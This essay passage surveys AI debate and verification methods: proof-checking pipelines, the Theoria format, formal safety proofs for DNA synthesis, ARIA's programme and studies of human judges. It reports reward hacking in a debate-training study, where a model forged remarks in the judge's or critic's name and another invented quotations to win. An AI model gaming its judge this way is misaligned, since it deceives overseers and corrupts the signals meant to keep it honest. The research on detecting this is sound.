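The model that rewrites a proof might repair a gap without reporting it or create a new one, so another model call compares each part with the original. The rewriter gets up to three attempts, and if the third still doesn't match, the system uses it anyway. A final model call, the calibrator, reads the original proof and the reported errors, dismisses false alarms and gives the verdict. A fixed program checks only the format of the rewrite.

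### What the division into parts gains

Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with a single call that grades the whole proof:

| Benchmark | Material | Checking model | Result with separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | 200 AI-written proofs for competition problems | GPT-5.4 mini | finds about 90% of wrong steps, like the single call, with 28% fewer false alarms |
| ArxivMathGradingBench | 100 research papers with 109 errors that the authors later corrected | GPT-5.4 mini | finds more errors with fewer false alarms, but still misses about 40% |
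| FirstProofGradingBench | 16 AI-written proofs for research problems, with 24 errors found by referees | GPT-5.5 | finds 66% of errors instead of 54% |

The first two rows combine eight runs of each method, and an error counts as found if any run reports it. In the last row, which covers one run, 77% of the errors reported by the new method matched one of the referees' errors, compared with 76% for the single call.

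The gain on the research problems is encouraging but amounts to about three errors. Barkallah and colleagues also kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, and they used a model to judge whether a reported error matched one a referee had found. Some apparent false alarms on the research papers may be real errors that their authors never mentioned.

Splitting the work into small checks isn't enough to produce the gain. In one variant, the model skipped the rewrite and checked each original step in its own call, with the full solution in view. It took about 56 calls per solution to find as many wrong steps as the simple method found in one call, though it raised fewer false alarms. Another variant kept the rewrite and the separate checks but accepted every reported error as real, and it did worse than the simple method. The gain therefore also depends on the calibrator, which rereads the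 whole solution and can overrule the local verdicts. A debate that lets a model decide one isolated step would lack this correction unless Alice could answer false alarms herself.

### A licence for every change

The gap in Alice's proof is an unstated premise, p ≠ 3. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) propose a format to expose such premises. A model rewrites an argument as a series of states, each listing what has been established and what is still unknown. Each step to a new state must be justified by one of three things: a cited theorem or definition, a computation, or a fact stated directly in the problem.

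The licence must cover everything that changes. If Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) is the set of changes between two states and L(eᵢ) is the set of changes that the evidence eᵢ permits, the rule is

Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) ⊆ L(eᵢ)

Any premise that the licence depends on must already be in the earlier state. Alice's proof could look like this:

| Step | New entry | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | p is a prime greater than 2; is p² − 1 always a multiple of 24? | none; a judge compares it with the problem |
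| 1 | p is odd | citation: 2 is the only even prime |
| 2 | (p − 1)(p + 1) is a multiple of 8 | citation: one of two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4 |
| 3 | p is not a multiple of 3 | citation: a prime's only divisors are 1 and itself |
| 4 | (p − 1)(p + 1) is a multiple of 3 | citation: one of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3 |
| 5 | (p − 1)(p + 1) is a multiple of 24 | citation: 8 and 3 have no common factor |
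| 6 | yes, p² − 1 is always a multiple of 24 | computation: (p − 1)(p + 1) = p² − 1 |

Step 3 should fail, because the cited fact allows p to be 3. Alice could try to add "p ≠ 3" as a separate step, but that isn't given in the problem and no theorem implies it.

Different model calls judge different types of step. For example, one recalculates computations, and another checks that a cited result exists and applies. These judges can use tools such as web search, but no fixed program decides any step, even simple arithmetic. Further calls can overrule a rejection if all its objections are pedantic, or if a standard published convention resolves them. Theoria certifies an answer only if everything passes, and otherwise gives no answer.

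Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark covering many academic subjects. The model that proposed the answers could search the web and was right 83.8% of the time. Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key (91.4%, with a 95% interval from 84.5% to 95.4%). The error rate was therefore 8.6% among certified answers, compared with 16.2% among all proposed answers. Theoria declined to certify the other 80 answers, 58 of which were right.

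Simpler judges did just as well. Two models each rated their confidence in every answer, and of the 105 answers each rated highest, 97 were correct for one model and 98 for the other. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that accuracy alone doesn't justify their method. They also report that all 105 certified answers were right if defensible disagreements with the answer key count as correct. But when they had a panel of four models assess the nine disputed answers, the results clearly favored the key on one.

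The typed steps helped more with 95 proofs that each contained one planted error. GPT-5.5 checked every proof in both ways:

| Planted error | Caught with typed steps | Caught when grading the whole proof |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Invented citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

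Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted this pattern. A wrong number is as easy to spot in prose as in a list of states, but a missing premise becomes noticeable only when every change must be justified. However, a machine generated these errors, and nobody had trained it to fool Theoria's judges.

### Training against a judge without a calculator

Training rewards Alice for finding whatever the judge wrongly accepts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, measured this on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution in prose, and Bob criticises it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles. The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solves about two thirds of the problems on its own and doesn't change during training.

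The judge votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes she wins, and Bob's is the rest. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run where a program rewarded Alice for matching the reference answer:

| Source of Alice's reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without Bob | 72.6% |
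| Judge after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Program that compares answers | 77.3% |

Bob's critiques closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the program, but this is a gain of only about two percentage points. The study's estimate of a 99.9% chance that debate is better is too confident, because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. More importantly, Alice's accuracy held up through many steps of training past the peak when Bob was present, whereas without him it fell while her reward kept rising. This stability is valuable where no answer key exists, because nobody would know when to stop the training.

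Without Bob, Alice learned to write comments in the name of the judge or Bob. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of her solutions contained such comments. One of these solutions was for a problem about a secretary who receives letters 1 to 9 in order during the day. Each new letter goes on top of the pile, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the remaining letters.

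Alice answered 2⁷ = 128, one order for each set of letters from 1 to 7 that might still be in the pile. She added a remark that Bob couldn't find any flaws, although no Bob took part. The judge repeated her reasoning and approved it. But Alice had assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. Letter 9 could also arrive later in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can come at any of k + 1 places among them or be absent, which gives k + 2 orders. The correct total is

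Σ C(7, k) × (k + 2) = 704, for k from 0 to 7

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k letters out of seven. A short program that simulates every possible day would also find 704, and whoever wrote it wouldn't have to notice Alice's assumption. The judge had no means of running one.

Asking Alice to write in small steps didn't protect the judge. When she worked without Bob and had to number her steps and keep each one short, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the formatting left the model less capacity for the mathematics. Theoria avoids this problem by having a separate call rewrite the finished solution, but nobody has tested whether its judges would stay reliable under training.

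Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution even with the limit. In a separate experiment that used the correct answers to reward Bob, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

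### Errors that several models share

All these methods use a model's judgment in place of a person's judgment or a proof check. The small steps leave a record that Bob can challenge and a person can audit later. But if Alice, Bob and the judge all make the same mistake about a theorem, a step that relies on that mistake will pass. This risk is especially high in the training study because Alice and Bob are the same model and the judge is from the same model family.

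Repeated runs on the research problems show that a model can keep missing the same errors. When GPT-5.5 graded the whole proof once, it found 54% of the errors the referees had identified. If every run had an independent 54% chance of finding each error, two runs would find 79% and four would find 96%, but further runs added almost nothing. With Pseudo-Formalization, further runs raised the share only from 66% to 71%, though they all used the same rewrite, which may have hidden some errors from every run.

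Different methods share fewer errors, but their errors aren't clearly independent either. Of the 185 answers in Saldivar and Slivinski's test, 30 were wrong. In their comparison of errors, Theoria accepted eight wrong answers (one fewer than the answer key gives), and the two confidence ratings accepted eight and seven. All three accepted two of the same wrong answers. If they had failed independently on the 30 wrong answers, the expected number would be about 0.5. These counts are too small to measure the dependence precisely.

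Saldivar and Slivinski emphasise instead that most errors got past only some of the methods. Combining the methods does help, since 65 of the 67 answers that all three approved were right. But the solver wasn't trained against these judges. Such training would reward Alice for finding more answers like the two wrong ones that all three approved.

### Steps that a program could decide

A calculation with p = 3 refutes Alice's claim about primes. If she restricts it to primes greater than 3, a program can prove it for all of them by checking eight squares. Every such prime leaves a remainder of 1, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 or 23 when divided by 24, and the square of each of these remainders leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 24.

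Theoria's computation steps are the easiest to hand over to software. The judges missed one of 20 planted arithmetic errors, and a calculator would catch that error if someone entered the right expression. Saldivar and Slivinski suggest using algebra software for computations and Lean for citations, but haven't built either into their system.

Some proofs consist entirely of steps that are close to calculation. In the proofs in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), each step uses one or two cited equations to replace part of an expression. For example, given f(x) = x for every x, a step may replace f(a) with a. A short program can check this replacement by matching the two expressions against the equation.

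Ordinary mathematical prose needs autoformalization before a proof checker can verify it. *StepProof* (Hu and Grechuk, 2025) splits a prose proof into subproofs so that the checker can verify it sentence by sentence. In a debate, Alice might then have to formalize only the sentence that Bob disputes, though she would still need formal versions of every concept in it. Hu and Grechuk found that small manual changes to the prose improved their results, so a person may also have to prepare the text.

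A program can check that a cited paper exists, but deciding whether its theorem covers the case at hand requires understanding both the theorem and the case, unless someone has formalised them. A program also can't determine whether the starting state misreads the problem, for example by taking "at most" to mean "at least", or whether experts would accept a convention without comment.

Outside mathematics, even typed prose steps can be hard to write. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Theoria certified all seven answers in general physics but only seven of 22 in organic chemistry, where a plan for making a molecule depends on how several reactions will turn out.

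## Disputes about the physical world and about values

Both a proof checker and a model that reads prose need laboratory evidence to determine how a chemical reaction will turn out. Many disputes mix physical questions like this with calculations and disagreements about what is acceptable. Suppose a laboratory orders a 3,000-letter piece of DNA from a DNA synthesis company. Alice claims the sequence is safe to synthesise, and Bob denies it. AI safety researchers have argued over a similar case, a synthesis machine that makes DNA only when given a proof of safety.

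### One order, five kinds of leaf

Alice's claim breaks up into leaf claims of very different kinds:

| Kind of leaf | Example | What could decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The order shares no stretch of 50 letters with a certain gene | a program |
| Database lookup | The gene is not on the current list of controlled pathogens and toxins | a query |
| Measurement | The protein that the DNA encodes doesn't kill human cells in a dish at a given dose | an experiment |
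| Adequacy of the model | A protein that is harmless in the dish and in a computer model is harmless in people | expert judgment and later evidence |
| Acceptable risk | A remaining one-in-a-million chance of harm is low enough | people's values |

A computer can easily compare each of the order's 2,951 overlapping 50-letter stretches with the gene. DNA has four letters, so there are 4⁵⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible stretches of this length, which makes a chance match practically impossible. A person still has to choose the number 50 and decide what a match means, because harmless organisms share genes with dangerous relatives. The lookup is also quick, but a negative result shows only that nobody has put the gene on the list, and a newly designed sequence could be dangerous without being listed.

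In the experiment, an instrument counts the surviving cells and a program compares the count with a threshold that both sides accepted beforehand. But testing the protein requires making the DNA, and Alice and Bob are arguing about whether to make it. The judge could allow a tiny amount to be made in a sealed laboratory, but that is already a decision about risk.

Alice and Bob can both run the calculation and the lookup before the debate starts, so neither gains anything by contesting the results. A capable Bob will instead dispute the last two leaves, because no program can check them.

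### The case for a proof of safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) aims to make such leaves checkable by proof. It proposes that developers of high-risk AI systems provide a quantitative safety guarantee with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

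DNA screening is one of their examples. The world model describes how a molecule's structure relates to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make pathogens or toxic substances, and to accept useful ones. For each sequence, an AI agent must verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. In a debate, Alice would submit the proof of this bound, and a proof checker would replace the judge at that leaf.

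In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) imagine a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus and hires a laboratory to make it. They propose that every synthesis machine contain secure hardware that checks a proof of safety before the machine operates. An untrustworthy AI system could supply the proof, because checking one is simple, and a checker they cite has only 300 lines of Python. People would still write the specification, with help from AI.

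A model can be incomplete and still support a useful safety rule. Bridge engineers, for example, calculate loads with simplified models rather than modelling every atom, and they leave a margin for error. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate later fell to less than 0.4% per decade. They credit the drop to a deeper theoretical understanding, though this was probably not the only cause, since materials and inspections improved too.

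Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions would help a debate, because Bob could attack what is written instead of guessing what Alice has taken for granted.

Their other argument is weaker. They reason that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system powerful enough to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must predict the world well. But an attacker needs to predict the effects of only one harmful sequence, while a proof of safety has to rule out every way a sequence could do harm, which requires far more knowledge.

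### What the proof would leave out

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for testing Python programs, objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. He supports formal verification as one method among several, but thinks a proof that DNA is safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

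The same gap separated the first Lean theorem about Alice's midpoint function from the Java program that failed despite it. A valid proof about a model of human biology would be just as irrelevant if the model left out the reaction that makes someone ill.

Even a perfect theory of physics can't predict what will happen without a starting state. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. They propose to infer those facts cautiously from data. Simulations are still far from covering a human body. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple bacterial cell. A human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells, no two bodies are alike, and some harms take years to appear.

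Harm is also difficult to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that the term is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute, such as the survival of cells in a dish, may track harm well for ordinary sequences. But an AI system that searches for sequences that pass this test may find one that leaves the cells alive and still harms people.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue for insisting on proof anyway. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof of every statement that holds in all mathematical structures satisfying the axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it that a powerful AI system may find. The argument is sound for a computer whose program and memory the axioms describe completely. For the DNA order, a missing proof may only mean that the axioms omit some fact about human cells. The violation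 then occurs in a world that fits the axioms but may not be ours.

They also compare their scheme with drug approval, where a company must satisfy experts that its product is safe. The comparison supports their critics' case, because companies show safety mainly by giving the drug to volunteers and measuring the effects.

### Conservative models and narrower claims

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The real system then meets the specification with probability at least

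(1 − ε)ⁿ

If a step is one day and ε is 0.1%, this gives a 97% guarantee for a month but only 69% for a year. A 99% guarantee for a year requires an ε of about 1 in 36,000. The arithmetic is mechanical, but ε can't be derived by proof. Somebody has to estimate it from experiments, and Bob can dispute the estimate.

Another reply is to describe a complicated system by a set of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction, and to require the proof to hold for all of them. For the DNA order, the set could include every immune response that doctors have recorded and some more extreme ones. A wider set is more likely to include what really happens, but it also leaves more harmless sequences without a proof, and if the set is wide enough, the machine refuses every order.

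Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor a system while it runs and switch to a safe backup when observations contradict the model. This works if the first errors are mild, but does little if the first observation to contradict the model is an outbreak.

The most convincing reply is to make a narrower claim. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens achievable soon. Alice could claim only that the synthesiser's software refuses any order that shares a stretch of 50 letters with a sequence on a fixed list. This is a claim about a program, like the theorem about lean-zip, so proving it doesn't require simulating a human body. The software would block known dangers, but not dangerous sequences missing from the list.

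The judge would also need evidence that the machine in the laboratory is the one the proof describes, with the same software and no hidden changes. This requires an inspection or tamper-resistant hardware, which then becomes part of the trusted base.

### Britain's programme turns to cybersecurity

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has put £59 million into making such guarantees practical, through a programme running from mid-2024 to late 2027. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that the original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

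AI models then improved faster than ARIA had expected. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) said it had stopped a call for machine-learning teams shortly before applications closed because many of the abilities those teams were meant to develop would probably arrive soon anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went into tools for writing and checking formal models, specifications and proofs. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

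ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page reports that the agency also dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems and moved its applications work mainly to cybersecurity. Existing projects continue, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 professionals before building its models. ARIA accepts further proposals in quarterly cycles, and the current cycle closes on 31 October 2026.

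ARIA gives the pace of AI progress as its reason for this change of direction, so the change isn't evidence that models of the physical world have failed. But it means the programme's next demonstrations will mostly concern computer systems, which have clearer specifications than human biology, so they will reveal little about whether anyone could prove that a DNA sequence is safe.

### Waiting for an outcome

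Whether the protein kills cells, and whether a harmless result in the dish carries over to people, are questions with right answers that nobody knows yet. The judge can leave such a leaf open and score the debaters when the evidence arrives. Suppose Alice gives a probability of 2% that the protein will kill the cells, and Bob gives 30%. A common scoring rule takes the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the cells die and 0 if they survive:

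| Outcome | Alice's penalty | Bob's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cells survive | 0.0004 | 0.09 |
| Cells die | 0.9604 | 0.49 |

A debater minimises its expected penalty by stating the probability it believes. Once a laboratory has reported the result, a program can calculate the penalty.

Disputes about rare harms are much harder to settle this way. As with random tests of a program, showing that a harm affects fewer than one person in a million would take about three million trials, here volunteers, with no case of harm. And if the possible harm is an epidemic, waiting to see whether it happens defeats the purpose of the debate.

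More evidence doesn't resolve every disagreement. Suppose everyone accepts that making the sequence has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an outbreak that kills a million people, and that it will otherwise lead to a treatment that saves two lives. The expected loss is one life, and the expected gain is almost two. Two judges who make no factual or mathematical mistake can still disagree about whether to approve the order. One may approve it, while the other refuses because he thinks saving two lives doesn't justify any avoidable chance of a million deaths.

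The claim "the sequence is safe" combines a prediction with a standard. Alice and Bob should split it into two claims, that the chance of harm is below one in a million and that a chance this small is acceptable. The judge can then look for evidence on the prediction without treating the standard as something a biologist could measure.

### Writing values down

Miranda suspects that even the standard could be formalised. He sees no principled reason why a rich enough language couldn't express feelings, values and relationships, including love. One way to test this is to write down a value exactly and see whether people accept what follows from it.

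One possible rule is that the company should make a sequence whenever the expected number of lives saved exceeds the expected number lost. Lean could check that the rule approves the order above. Bob could then prove that it also approves a sequence with a 10% chance of killing a million people, as long as the sequence is expected to save at least 100,001. A judge who rejects this consequence has learned that the rule doesn't express her values. Alice might then add a limit on the chance of a catastrophe, and Bob would look for another unacceptable consequence.

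This procedure can expose a bad formula for one person's values but can't prove that a formula is right. Learning the formula from people's behaviour has a similar limit. Dalrymple and colleagues report that even an infinite supply of most kinds of data would fit several different descriptions of what a person wants. On their scale of specifications from 0 to 7, only level 7 covers everything people might want in every situation.

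Miranda's claim is also limited to expressing values. He leaves it to people to know what they want, which he suspects may be inseparable from being human. Even if he is right, two people could write down exact but incompatible standards. A proof checker could verify which orders each standard permits, but not which standard the company should adopt.

Ammann treats acceptable risk as a choice that the people it affects must see as legitimate, and the ARIA programme includes research on how groups could deliberate or bargain over it. Suppose three groups would accept risks of at most 1 in a million, 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion. A computer can calculate the middle value, 1 in 10 million, and the average, about 1 in 2.7 million, but somebody has to choose which one the company uses as its limit. An order with a risk of 1 in 5 million passes if the company uses the average and fails if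 it uses the middle value.

### How well people judge facts they can't check

Two studies measured how debate affects judges who already hold a view. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge 121 factual claims that experts had checked against journal articles. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, one copy argued for a single answer, which was right about half the time. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

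*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covers ten scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most people, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. The researchers wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words. The five experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the subject. The researchers also used several weaker models as judges.

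The table shows the share of correct answers before and after each procedure:

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: all people | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues: people | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |
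| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | not tested |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | not tested |

Debate improved human judgment in both studies, while a single adviser could make it worse. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a mainstream judge who had started with the right one, the judge abandoned the right answer in about 60% of 76 sessions. Rahman and colleagues report an improvement of 15.2% for mainstream judges, but this is the gap in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Debate raised these judges' accuracy by 6.9 percentage points. For sceptics, the gap between the two procedures was 4.7 points and could be due to chance.

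People's accuracy is still low for deciding a leaf. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people were right 57.6% of the time after a debate, compared with 50% for guessing. Their stated confidence helps a little. In a larger pool of participants, keeping only judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but discarded almost three quarters of the judgments. Rahman and colleagues scored confidence with the same squared penalty that could score Alice and Bob. The average penalty was 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after consultancy, compared with 0.25 for always reporting 50%.

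The contrast between people and models is less clear than Carro and colleagues' title suggests. All three models in the table began with far more correct answers than people did, so they had less room to improve. After debate, GPT-5.2's gain was statistically significant, but Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not. When the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false belief, most started near 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1% but left Claude Sonnet 4 at about 51%. An instructed belief may also work quite differently from one a person has held for years.

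Rahman and colleagues found a more favourable result for AI judges. Models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people. The two studies used different models and subjects, so neither shows which kind of judge is better in general.

Both studies used models as debaters without training them to persuade these judges, and every question had an answer key. The results are therefore relevant to leaves such as whether the evidence supports a biological model, but they don't measure how well debate helps people decide what risk to accept.

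### Why a safety case needs good human input

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketched one for an AI system trained by debate. Their argument depends on the claim that a system that performs well in debates is mostly honest. Because training rewards a debater for winning, this claim follows only if the judges' decisions usually favour the truth.

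If judges give too much weight to reassuring results from cells in a dish, Alice will learn to steer disputes about DNA towards such results, and every win will reinforce the habit. A perfect program for comparing sequences won't correct this, since she has no reason to steer the dispute towards a question the program can settle. Longer training makes the problem worse, so the safety case needs separate evidence that people answer this kind of question well.

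Using several judges can improve accuracy if their mistakes are independent. In Carro and colleagues' study, the accuracy of human groups deciding by majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident judges were given more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no measurable improvement. But voting amplifies whatever tendency the judges share. The majority of 101 independent judges is right about 94% of the time if each has a 57.6% chance of being right, but only about 4% of the time if each has a 41.3% chance, as people did before the debate.

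The leaf about acceptable risk has no answer key to measure the judges against. In doubly-efficient debate, a human query returns yes with a fixed probability, but for this leaf the probability depends on whom the judge asks. Employees of the company that ordered the DNA may accept a risk that people living near the laboratory would refuse. The safety case therefore has to state whose answer counts and why those people have the right to accept the risk for everyone else it affects.
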